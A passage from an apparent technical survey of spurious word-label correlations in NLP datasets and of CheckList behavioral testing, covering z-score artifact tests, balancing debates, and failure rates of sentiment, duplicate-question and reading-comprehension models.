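Among thousands of words, some will have high scores by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 1% by the number of words they test, about 28,000 for SNLI. This sets the threshold at a z-score of roughly 5, and the invented word's score is above it.

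Earlier studies ranked words by p̂, or by a measure that gives the same order, and dropped rare words at an arbitrary cutoff. The z-score accounts for frequency directly. A word with 26 positive occurrences out of 40 also has a p̂ of 0.65, but its z-score is only 1.9. A word with 40,000 occurrences passes the threshold if just 51.3% of them are positive. A high z-score is therefore strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be weak.

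### Words that stand out

In SNLI, far more words exceed the threshold than expected from earlier rankings, and many are function words. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These patterns probably come from the annotators' standard ways of writing hypotheses, such as adding a purpose to make one neutral.

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) counted words in premises and hypotheses separately. Among hypothesis words, "outside" scored 102 for entailment, "friends" scored 56 and "tall" 53 for neutral, and "sleeping" scored 93 and "nobody" 68 for contradiction. "Nobody" is the more reliable sign of contradiction, but "sleeping" scores higher because it is more common.

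For parsing, Gardner and colleagues tested verb-preposition pairs in the training data. Many of the pairs in the parsing contrast set were above the threshold or close to it, which supports the suspicion about the parser. They don't count the nearly perfect correlation for "have" and "of" as an artifact, because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in modern English. This exception fits badly with their assumption.

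To check whether models pick up these correlations, they gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, and then the reverse. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher with the high-scoring words than with the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may give the same word less weight in a full sentence.

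Other dataset builders have since adopted the test. *WANLI* (2022) applied it to NLI pairs written partly by GPT-3 and also found correlated words. These words, such as "second" and "was", were mostly different from those in MultiNLI and harder to explain. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of commonsense facts, set p₀ to each label's share of the data, so that a word doesn't look suspicious just because one label is more common. With p₀ set this way, 83 of its 3,852 words had a detectable correlation with a label.

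### How annotators create a correlation

Gardner and colleagues model annotator bias as selective rejection. An annotator draws an example from an ideal source in which no single word predicts the label. If the example contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label for it, the annotator discards it with probability *r* and draws again. They claim only that the results look similar, not that people really think this way.

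Take 100 texts with the word "amazing", 50 positive and 50 negative. The annotator keeps all the positive ones and a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones, so the share of positive texts among those kept is

50 ÷ (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

This is 50% if *r* is 0 and 100% if *r* is 1. The invented word's 65% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.46.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but it does make it easier to detect. With an *r* of 0.05, the share is 51.3%, which gives a z-score of 0.5 at 400 occurrences and 5.1 at 40,000. Gardner and colleagues define an artifact as a statistically significant deviation, and they conclude that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. A random 24% of SNLI is as biased as the whole, and they found many fewer artifacts in it only because fewer deviations are significant in a smaller sample.

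Using more annotators helps if their biases differ, because one person's habits then offset another's. It doesn't help with habits they all share, for instance because they read the same worked example in the instructions.

### When edits remove a correlation

The same model shows what happens when someone edits the examples in a biased dataset and labels the results. For the edited texts that contain a given word, let *s* be the share whose label changed in editing, and *e* the share in which the editor inserted the word. If editors choose which words to change independently of everything else, the share of these texts with the favored label is

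[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] ÷ (2 − r)

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, this equals one half in exactly three cases: the original data had no bias (*r* = 0), the editor inserted every occurrence of the word (*e* = 1), or half of the edits changed the label (*s* = ½). The first case needs no repair, and the second would require adding every word to every text that lacks it, so Gardner and colleagues advise editors to change the label about half the time.

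However, the proposition covers only the edited texts. CAD also includes the originals, which changes the best value of *s*. The table starts from a word with a 65% share and assumes that editors neither insert nor delete it.

| How often the edit changes the label | Share in the edited texts | Share in originals and edited texts together |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 65% |
| Half the time | 50% | 57.5% |
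| Always | 35% | 50% |

If editors always change the label, the correlation between a word and the label reverses in the edited texts and cancels out in the combined set, as it did for "horror" in the film reviews. Changing the label half the time removes the correlation only from the edited texts.

Either recipe can fail, because real editors don't choose words independently of the label. Suppose "terrible" is uninformative in the original data, and an editor makes 100 positive reviews negative, inserting "terrible" in 40 of them. Counted alone, these 40 occurrences, all in negative reviews, give "terrible" a z-score above 6. Editors cause the same problem in NLI when they add "not" to create contradictions. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing can realistically meet their independence assumptions, so they offer the result as guidance and recommend monitoring the z-scores as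 edits come in.

They compared the words in two of the expert contrast sets with those in the original examples. For the median word in BoolQ's yes/no questions, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time. Many words in the original questions were significantly correlated with "yes", but almost none were in the edited ones. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words correlated with a label as the originals.

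The proposition predicts this, but the evidence is limited. The published contrast sets contain only 339 edited BoolQ questions, so few words can occur often enough to reach the threshold. Two effects could also explain the film review result. Background words may have reversed their correlations with the label, while words like "terrible" kept theirs because editors inserted them to match the new label.

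### Pizza, "delicious" and "wasn't"

The obvious objection to the competency assumption is that "excellent" predicts a positive review because of what it means. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines this objection with a toy language in which every review consists of a food, a verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". Some verbs are negated ("wasn't"). The sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective but not on the food.

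Eisenstein distinguishes two properties of a word. It is informative if knowing that it occurs helps predict the label. The label is invariant to it if changing the word would never change the label. In the toy language, each part can become informative for a different reason:

- **The food** is informative if reviewers happen to like pizza more than sushi. If 65% of pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" changes nothing.
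- **The verb** is informative if negation is more common in reviews of one sentiment than in the other.
- **The adjective** is informative unless negation is so common that "delicious" appears equally often in both kinds of review. If 90% of positive and 90% of negative reviews use a plain verb, 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive, without any bias on anyone's part.

All three parts are uninformative only if pizza and sushi are equally popular and reviewers negate half of their sentences in both positive and negative reviews, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Even then, changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment. A word like "pizza" can therefore be informative even though changing it doesn't affect the label, and a word like "wasn't" can be uninformative even though the label depends on it.

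Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will fail the competency test, so the test can't identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task. The correlations to remove are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word wouldn't change the label. These are also the least likely to hold in other data, since reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. This criterion is close to Kaushik and colleagues' causal definition of a spurious cue, and it doesn't require removing the correlation between "excellent" and a positive label.

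It also does not class "not" as a spurious cue, and Eisenstein is less comfortable with that result. The strong link between negation and contradiction was one of the discoveries that first made researchers worry about spurious cues. But the label depends on the verb as much as on the adjective, so neither property gives a reason to object to "not" and accept "delicious".

### Training a model to be invariant

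Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply invariance to the model instead of the label. An analyst names something that shouldn't affect the prediction, *Z*, such as a film's genre. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

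Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about the same film in another genre, so Veitch and colleagues look for a statistical pattern that every invariant model must show on ordinary data, and penalize the model during training for departing from it. The right pattern depends on the causal relationships in the data.

If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer has a star rating in mind and then writes, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for every genre among reviews with the same rating. The distributions can differ across all reviews, because if horror films in the dataset really have lower ratings, even a perfect model will predict lower ratings for them on average. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the predictions must have the same distribution for every genre across all reviews,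 provided that the link between genre and the label comes from a common cause.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced common words in Amazon reviews with marked versions, such as "thexxxxx" for "the", so that the marks predicted the score. In this setup, the label causes the text. The penalty that matches this causal direction lowered the share of predictions that flipped with the marks to 1.4%, while the other penalty lowered it to 2.8% at best. On another task with real reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

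The method requires measuring *Z* and knowing the direction of causation, which isn't always clear for sentiment. A model can also show the right pattern without being invariant. On MultiNLI, Veitch and colleagues took *Z* to be the presence of a negation word, and the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model had been least accurate. Yet full invariance to negation would be a mistake, because adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the gold label. The penalty probably helped because it encourages similar predictions only among examples with the same label, which a model can achieve while handling negation correctly.

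### The limits of balancing

Dataset builders can add or remove examples until no single word predicts the label, instead of changing how the model learns. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this does either too little or too much. Their first example has four training texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set passes the competency test. A model can still memorize the four phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

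Balancing word pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but it can also remove what the model should learn. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. If the builder balances pairs too, nothing remains to learn. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves no signal. Gardner and colleagues proposed balancing only single features, so this objection applies to extending their principle, but Schwartz and Stanovsky see no reason to stop at single words.

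Combinations do give away answers in practice. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on word counts, word pairs and readability scores from 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models. On nine benchmarks, the classifiers' agreement with the right answers exceeded 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models from four of eleven developers, including OpenAI and Meta, tended to do better on the questions these classifiers got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, because those questions may be easier.

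Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People rely on defaults when a text leaves something out, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data without such correlations would have no defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to the training data, let models decline to answer when a text is ambiguous, and train on fewer labeled examples. They do, however, want models to unlearn social stereotypes.

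Balancing SNLI has had modest but positive results. Wu and colleagues removed training pairs that contributed to the highest z-scores, which left 127,000 of 549,000. BERT then scored 80.5% on the Hard part of the test set, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, compared with 80.3% after training on all of SNLI. Its accuracy on the full test set fell from 90.5% to 84.9%. When they added filtered pairs from a text generator trained to avoid the flagged features, BERT scored 82.8% on the Hard part and 88.1% on the full test set. Adding over three million pairs from a generator without that training gave only 80.8% on the Hard part, so the gain didn't come from quantity alone.

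### Where the definitions disagree

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, try to resolve the dispute by defining two probabilities for a word. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. They define spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency. "Titanic" in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient, while "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient.

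The table applies the definitions to an invented negative review, "This horror film is not excellent". It assumes that "horror" and "not" are more common in the dataset's negative reviews and "excellent" in its positive ones.

| What makes a word spurious | "horror" | "excellent" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the label (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
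| It correlates with the label, but changing it wouldn't change the label (Eisenstein) | Spurious | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| It reflects something the analyst says shouldn't matter (Veitch and colleagues) | Spurious if the analyst names genre | Legitimate for sentiment | Depends on the analyst |
| It is not sufficient for the label (Joshi and colleagues) | Spurious and irrelevant | Slightly spurious | Spurious but necessary |

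Schwartz and Stanovsky accept the first definition for the sake of argument and extend it to phrases such as "not excellent". They would still let a model treat "excellent" as praise by default.

In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, balancing the data worked better for an irrelevant feature than for a necessary one. They trained RoBERTa on balanced MultiNLI data in which every hypothesis shared most of its words with the premise. Word overlap couldn't predict the label in this set, but the model did poorly on pairs with little overlap, especially entailments. When they applied the same procedure to an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, the model did about equally well with and without it.

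Necessary words are also harder to test. An editor who wants to change the gold label without removing "not" has to change something else, and the model may fail because of that change. RoBERTa correctly labeled 93.6% of the non-entailment pairs with high word overlap in MultiNLI, but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a challenge set built to test the same weakness. The HANS pairs also require the model to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice.

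If a model calls the invented review positive, Gardner and colleagues would blame its reliance on "excellent", while Joshi and colleagues would blame its failure to combine "excellent" with "not". Adding negative reviews that contain "not excellent" should help in either case, because it makes "excellent" less informative and gives the model more practice with negation.

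## CheckList applied to sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension

Word statistics can show that "excellent" predicts praise in a dataset, but not whether a particular model can handle "not excellent". To test this directly, one can give the model many simple sentences whose meaning depends on negation and count its mistakes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general procedure called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, and provided software for writing the sentences. They found high failure rates in models that matched or beat people on standard benchmarks. The paper won the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing.

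### A matrix borrowed from software testing

In software engineering, behavioral or black-box testing means checking a program's outputs without looking at its code. CheckList applies this approach to language models. It needs only a model's predictions, so it also works on commercial systems whose training data and design are secret.

The tester fills in a matrix whose rows are capabilities that most language tasks require and whose columns are three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, order in time, negation, coreference (what a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who does what to whom) and logic. Some cells stay empty. In the paper's example matrix for Google's sentiment system, the vocabulary row has tests of all three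 types, with failure rates of 15.0%, 16.2% and 34.6%. The negation row has only one type, with a failure rate of 76.4%.

The minimum functionality test (MFT) is modeled on the unit test, which checks one small component of a program on inputs with known outputs. A neural network has no separate component for negation, so an MFT for negation uses short labeled sentences in which little besides negation affects the label.

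The invariance test (INV) and the directional expectation test (DIR) come from metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998 and helps when nobody knows a program's correct output. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but does know that *x* and −*x* have the same square. If a program returns two different results, at least one is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such rules as an implication between a relation on inputs and a relation on outputs:

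R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In an INV, *x*₂ might be *x*₁ with a different city, and the output relation is that both get the same prediction. In a DIR, the output relation is a direction, such as "no more positive than before", or a fixed label. For example, if two duplicate questions are about the population of England and the tester changes England to Turkey in one, the model must predict that they are no longer duplicates. Neither type needs gold labels for the original texts, so the tester can use any collection of tweets. Unlike the rule about squares, which is exact, a rule about text holds only if the edit does what the tester intended.

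### From one sentence to hundreds

To turn "I didn't love the food" into a larger test, the tester replaces some words with slots to make the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". The software then fills the slots with every combination of words from the tester's lists. With two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"), this produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Three lists of ten entries each would produce 1,000.

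CheckList can use RoBERTa, a masked language model pretrained to predict hidden words, to suggest words for its templates. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists. CheckList can also combine RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of word relations, to find synonyms that suit the context. It includes lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions, and functions for standard edits such as swapping two neighboring letters.

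### One test of each type for an airline

The following tests use an invented tweet, "Smooth flight to Denver today, thanks", and invented scores. A model with two labels gives "positive" a probability *p* and predicts positive if *p* is above 0.5.

- **MFT.** The template above produces "I didn't love the flight", with the gold label negative. The model passes if it predicts negative.
- **INV.** The tester changes Denver to Dallas. The model fails only if its predicted label changes *and* its probability changes by more than 0.1. A drop from 0.54 to 0.47 flips the label but is too small to count. A drop from 0.95 to 0.70 is large, but the label is still positive. A drop from 0.58 to 0.41 is a failure.
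- **DIR.** The tester adds "You are lame." The tweet should not become more positive, so the model fails if *p* rises by more than 0.1. A rise from 0.30 to 0.38 passes, and a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 fails.

A model that gives every input the same score would pass both the INV and this DIR, because the DIR only detects movement in the wrong direction. A tester needs MFTs or a DIR with a fixed label to detect excessive invariance.

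High confidence further weakens some directional expectation tests (DIRs). Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found that BERT's average confidence on CheckList's sentiment tests was 0.97. One kind of DIR adds a softening word such as "somewhat" and requires that confidence not rise by more than 0.1. A prediction that starts at 0.97 can't fail this test because its confidence can rise by at most 0.03.

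### Sentiment: negation, cities and added insults

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models that they had trained on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The models scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2. The companies advertised their services for social media, so the invariance (INV) and directional expectation (DIR) tests used tweets about airlines. The table gives failure rates in percent for some of the tests.

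| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT: short sentence with an opinion word | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MFT: short neutral sentence | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| INV: location changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| DIR: negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| MFT: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
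| MFT: negation at the end | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| MFT: negated praise, with other words between | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| MFT: opinion that changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

A typical sentence with negation at the end is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The test accepts both positive and neutral, so a model fails only by calling the sentence negative. The failures suggest that the commercial systems treated "awful" as negative without connecting "wasn't" to it, as a word-counting classifier would. The label is hard to dispute, but the sentences are so similar that a failure rate of 100% may reflect one repeated mistake. RoBERTa was trained on SST-2, as BERT was, but failed only 7.2% of the time, so training on that dataset doesn't necessarily cause the error.

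The label is less certain for "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The test accepts only negative, though a reader could reasonably call the sentence neutral. A system that predicted neutral would fail without having misread the sentence, and its answer would count the same toward the failure rate as a prediction of positive.

On ordinary SST-2 sentences containing a negation, BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about one point below their overall accuracy. These sentences make up 18% of a validation set of 872, or about 157, so BERT got roughly 13 of them wrong. This high accuracy is compatible with the MFT results because in many sentences the negation doesn't determine the sentiment, or other words also indicate it. Film critics may also rarely put the negation at the end, so a model could handle the common patterns and still fail the rare one.

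Google's system changed its prediction in 20.8% of the location tests, for example when a tweet about missing something in San Jose was edited to say Denver. The system may have learned to associate certain places with good or bad news. But the failure rate also depends on the number of replacements in each test case. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's formal version of the invariance test (INV), a model passes a case only if its prediction stays the same for every edited version. If each new city had an independent 2.3% chance of changing the prediction, the model would fail 20.8% of cases with ten new cities.

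Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made Google's score clearly more positive in 34.6% of cases, which is harder to explain. The system may average the scores of individual sentences. If a furious tweet scores 0.05 and the mild insult scores 0.35, the average is 0.20. That rise of 0.15 counts as a failure even though the system rated both sentences as negative. The flaw would then be in how the system combines scores rather than in its vocabulary, but outsiders can't check this because the system is closed.

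The results on neutral sentences are weak evidence about how BERT and RoBERTa handle vocabulary. Both models were fine-tuned on SST-2, which has only two labels, so neither learned a neutral one. Ribeiro and colleagues instead counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between 1/3 and 2/3. A model with an average confidence of 0.97 will seldom give a probability in that range, regardless of how it interprets the words in a sentence like "The company is Australian."

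The missing neutral label also affects the fairness tests, which use sentences like "I am a black woman." The commercial systems always rated these sentences neutral. BERT always predicted negative if the sentence contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive if it contained "Asian" or "straight". Without a neutral label, BERT had to predict either positive or negative, but that doesn't explain why its prediction depended on the group.

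### Duplicate questions: names, "before" and "not"

BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 91% on QQP, above the human score. These are their failure rates, in percent, on some of the MFTs in *Beyond Accuracy*.

| Question pair | Expected answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Duplicate | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Different | 71.4 | 100.0 |
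| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Duplicate | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / … before 10pm? | Different | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent? / … after becoming an agent? | Different | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| How can I become a person who is not biased? / … a biased person? | Different | 18.6 | 0.0 |
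| How can I become a positive person? / … a person who is not negative? | Duplicate | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Is Mark Wright a photographer? / … an accredited photographer? | Different | 78.4 | 78.0 |

Three of the four tests with swapped roles suggest that RoBERTa classifies questions as duplicates based simply on whether the two names come in the same order. This rule gives the wrong answer for Nicole and Heather, for Anna and Benjamin, and for Danielle and Alyssa. It gives the right answer for Sean and Ethan, because the names change places and the questions are not duplicates. RoBERTa should therefore pass that test if it follows the rule, but its published failure rate is 100%.

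An error in the test probably explains this. Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that the released suite labels such pairs as duplicates, apparently by accident, and corrected the label in their own work. If Ribeiro and colleagues computed the published rates with the wrong label, RoBERTa gave the right answer every time and BERT's true failure rate was 28.6%. It seems much less likely that RoBERTa distinguishes perfectly between mutual relations like "related to" and one-sided ones like "hurting" but gets every answer backwards, though only the original predictions could show which explanation is right.

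In the two tests with "not", BERT answered "different" almost equally often, in 81.4% of the pairs about bias and 81.6% of the pairs about being positive, but that answer is right for only one of the tests. Both models seem to treat a "not" in only one of the questions as a sign that the questions differ, much as SNLI models treat it as a sign of contradiction. A low failure rate on simple negation therefore doesn't show that a model understands negation.

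BERT's failures on "before" and "after" suggest that it relies on word overlap, since the questions share nearly every word. Another explanation is that QQP contains few pairs that differ only in this word, so BERT had little chance to learn that the word matters. RoBERTa never failed on the template about someone's career but failed 34.4% of the time on the one about eating, so whether it handles "before" correctly depends on the rest of the sentence.

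Models that treat a question about a photographer and one about an accredited photographer as duplicates may have learned this from QQP's labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth quote a QQP pair in which one question is about the cost of building "an Android app" in India and the other is about the cost of building a "basic" one. The pair is labeled duplicate. A model trained on such labels may learn to ignore an extra adjective, in which case the MFT measures a disagreement between the testers and the annotators.

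Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether models rely too much on names. In one directional expectation test, they kept the first word and the names in a question and had RoBERTa fill in the rest, so that the new question should differ from the original. BERT still answered "duplicate" in 30.0% of cases, though some of these answers may be valid, because a machine-written question can happen to ask the same thing as the original. But when they changed a name in only one question of a pair, for instance from Donald Trump to John Green, BERT also answered "duplicate" in 35.1% of cases. This second result suggests that BERT pays too little attention to names, so no single shortcut explains both results.

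### Reading comprehension: the doctor and the secretary

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of Wikipedia passages with questions from crowd workers, and the model answers by selecting words from the passage. A large version of BERT had an F1 of 93.2 on it, but did badly on MFTs with passages of one or two short sentences:

- **Subject and object.** From "Richard bothers Elizabeth", BERT answered that Richard is bothered. It failed 60.8% of such cases, and 95.7% when the passage had three people.
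- **"Before" and "after".** "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did. Who became a farmer last?" The failure rate was 82.9%, and in this example BERT chose Logan.
- **Negated questions.** "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" BERT failed every case.
- **Properties.** Given "a tiny purple box", BERT answered that its size is "purple". The failure rate was 82.4%.

In all four examples, BERT chose a word close to the ones that the question repeats or refers to, such as "Mark" beside "actor" and "purple" beside "box". This strategy works well if a passage contains only one plausible answer near those words, as ordinary SQuAD passages may. But the short tests also look quite unlike the training data. Cho and colleagues found that inputs in SQuAD2, a later version of the dataset, average 137 words. The MFTs can't rule out that BERT would handle some of these distinctions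 better in a full paragraph.

Failure rates also depend on how answers are scored. Given a passage that described Stephanie as an Indian accountant and a question about her job, BERT answered "Indian accountant". CheckList counted this as a failure, as it did 49.4% of similar cases. SQuAD's own F1 score would give the answer two thirds of full credit, and many readers would accept it.

The most informative test swaps the genders of the two people in a fixed template. The passage is "{Person 1} is not a doctor, {Person 2} is", and the question is "Who is a doctor?"

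| Who has the job | Failure rate for "doctor" | Failure rate for "secretary" |
|---|---|---|
| The woman ("John is not …, Mary is") | 89.1% | 4.0% |
| The man ("Mary is not …, John is") | 3.2% | 60.5% |

BERT seems to rely on an association between gender and occupation because it can't use the negation to find the answer. If it had overlooked "not" and picked the first name, it would have failed equally often in both rows. A general preference for men's names could explain the figures for doctors, but the pattern reverses for secretaries. The sizes of the gaps are less certain because they come from one template and two occupations.

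The same figures show how much a failure rate depends on the words used to fill the template. BERT could appear to handle this form of negation correctly almost always or almost never, depending on who the doctor is.

### Testing with and without CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps other people find bugs. They first invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its system on public benchmarks and on its own datasets for negation and emojis, and it added new examples whenever customers reported bugs.

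The team thought of about 30 tests, half of them MFTs, and had time to implement about 20. Several of the tests were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, including ones for hashtags such as "#IHateYou", implicit negation ("I wish it was good"), and statements whose sentiment depends on what people expect ("There was no AC"). The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt CheckList. The paper gives no count of the bugs, though, and the session wasn't compared with five hours of the team's usual testing. The lead author also worked at Microsoft, and the researchers who developed the method helped the team implement the tests.

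In the other study, eighteen people with experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing BERT on QQP. All but one were new to the dataset. Of the three groups of six, the control group worked unaided, the second received short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third also received the template tools. Participants wrote only MFTs and rated each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model in production should have it). In the table, a serious bug is one rated 3 or higher, which means it is worth investigating and fixing.

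| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but raised the number of serious bugs found only from 5.5 to 6.2. That difference is smaller than the reported spread within the capabilities group (±1.7). This suggests that practitioners mainly lack ideas about what to test.

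Part of the gain may come from how bugs were counted, since each failed test counts as a separate bug and a person with a list of ten headings will write more separate tests. But serious bugs per test also rose from 0.38 to 0.54 with the list, so the list did more than increase the number of tests. Participants rated the bugs they found, but a rater who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical totals.

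### What the failure rates depend on

BERT appears to fail the full sentiment suite at least as often as it fails the tests in the published table, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe as a subset with high failure rates. Luz de Araujo and Roth ran a BERT sentiment classifier on the suite and reported 72.94 as the harmonic mean of its average pass rate and its SST-2 accuracy of 91.74%. This implies a pass rate of about 60% and a failure rate of about 40%, while the 17 failure rates published for BERT average 31%. The comparison is rough because Luz de Araujo and Roth don't allow the 0.1 tolerance, so they count more failures. Neither average estimates how often BERT would misclassify real tweets, since the testers chose what to include and in what proportion.

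Failure rates within a single capability depend heavily on the choice of template. RoBERTa's failure rates on the three negation tests in the sentiment table are 2.6%, 7.2% and 30.2%. Generating more sentences from one template gives a more precise failure rate for that template, but doesn't make the rate more representative of the capability. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) therefore measures diversity by the number of templates and slot words, and by how similar the sentences from different templates are.

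Rewording a template can even reverse a conclusion. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) examined tests of gender bias by rewording seven sentiment templates from an earlier study into 40 variants with similar content. For example, "The situation makes {person} feel {emotion}" became "{person} is feeling {emotion} due to the situation". RoBERTa's result changed category for 13 of the 40 variants. A significant bias toward men disappeared in nine cases, appeared in three and reversed in one. These results are differences between average scores, which may be more fragile than a failure rate near 100%, but a moderate failure rate on one template deserves the same caution.

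Seshadri and colleagues also note that template sentences are short, express one idea and lack the variety of natural text. However, the weakness with negation also appears outside CheckList's own templates. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), which uses language models to help write tests, reports accuracies of 46.9% and 70.5% on a negation test for two classifiers that score above 90% on SST-2. Ribeiro later worked on AdaTest, in which a language model proposes test cases. Templates are also hard to transfer to other languages. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) points out that CheckList can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but can't make several words in a sentence agree, as many languages require.

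INVs and DIRs can avoid artificial sentences by starting from real text, but then an automatic edit may change the gold label. In *AEON* (2022), people checked the output of existing testing tools and found that 44% of the test cases were false alarms for this reason and 57% read unnaturally. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) describes a synonym program that turns "to date" into "to appointment". Changing one city to another is much less likely to cause these problems than replacing arbitrary words, so these rates shouldn't be applied to CheckList's location tests.

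Cho and colleagues repeated such tests on larger models, running 36 metamorphic rules on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and the open model Hermes 2 across four tasks, including sentiment and NLI. The models broke the rules in 18% of cases on average, and GPT-4 in 14%. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand, 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little, such as a "misspelling" of "capital" as "apitpul". The models' answers also varied from run to run, and only 28% of the violations recurred in all ten runs.

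Cho and colleagues also measured how often these tests miss errors. In about 27% of cases, the model's original answer didn't match the gold label, but its answers still satisfied the rule, often because it repeated the mistake. Metamorphic tests therefore can't replace labeled data, though they are easy to run where labels don't exist. *LLMORPH* (2026) provides a tool for applying the method to prompted language models with unlabeled text.

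Once a suite is public, developers can train on it, and high pass rates may then mean little. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on part of each suite and tested it on the rest. It improved more on the behaviors included in training than on those left out. For reading comprehension, training on the suite alone reduced exact-match accuracy on SQuAD from 84.6% to 3.8%, even though the model passed most tests of the behaviors it was trained on. Mixing in ordinary SQuAD questions kept accuracy at 85.5%, but the model still did much better on those behaviors than on new ones.

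## Functional tests for hate speech detectors

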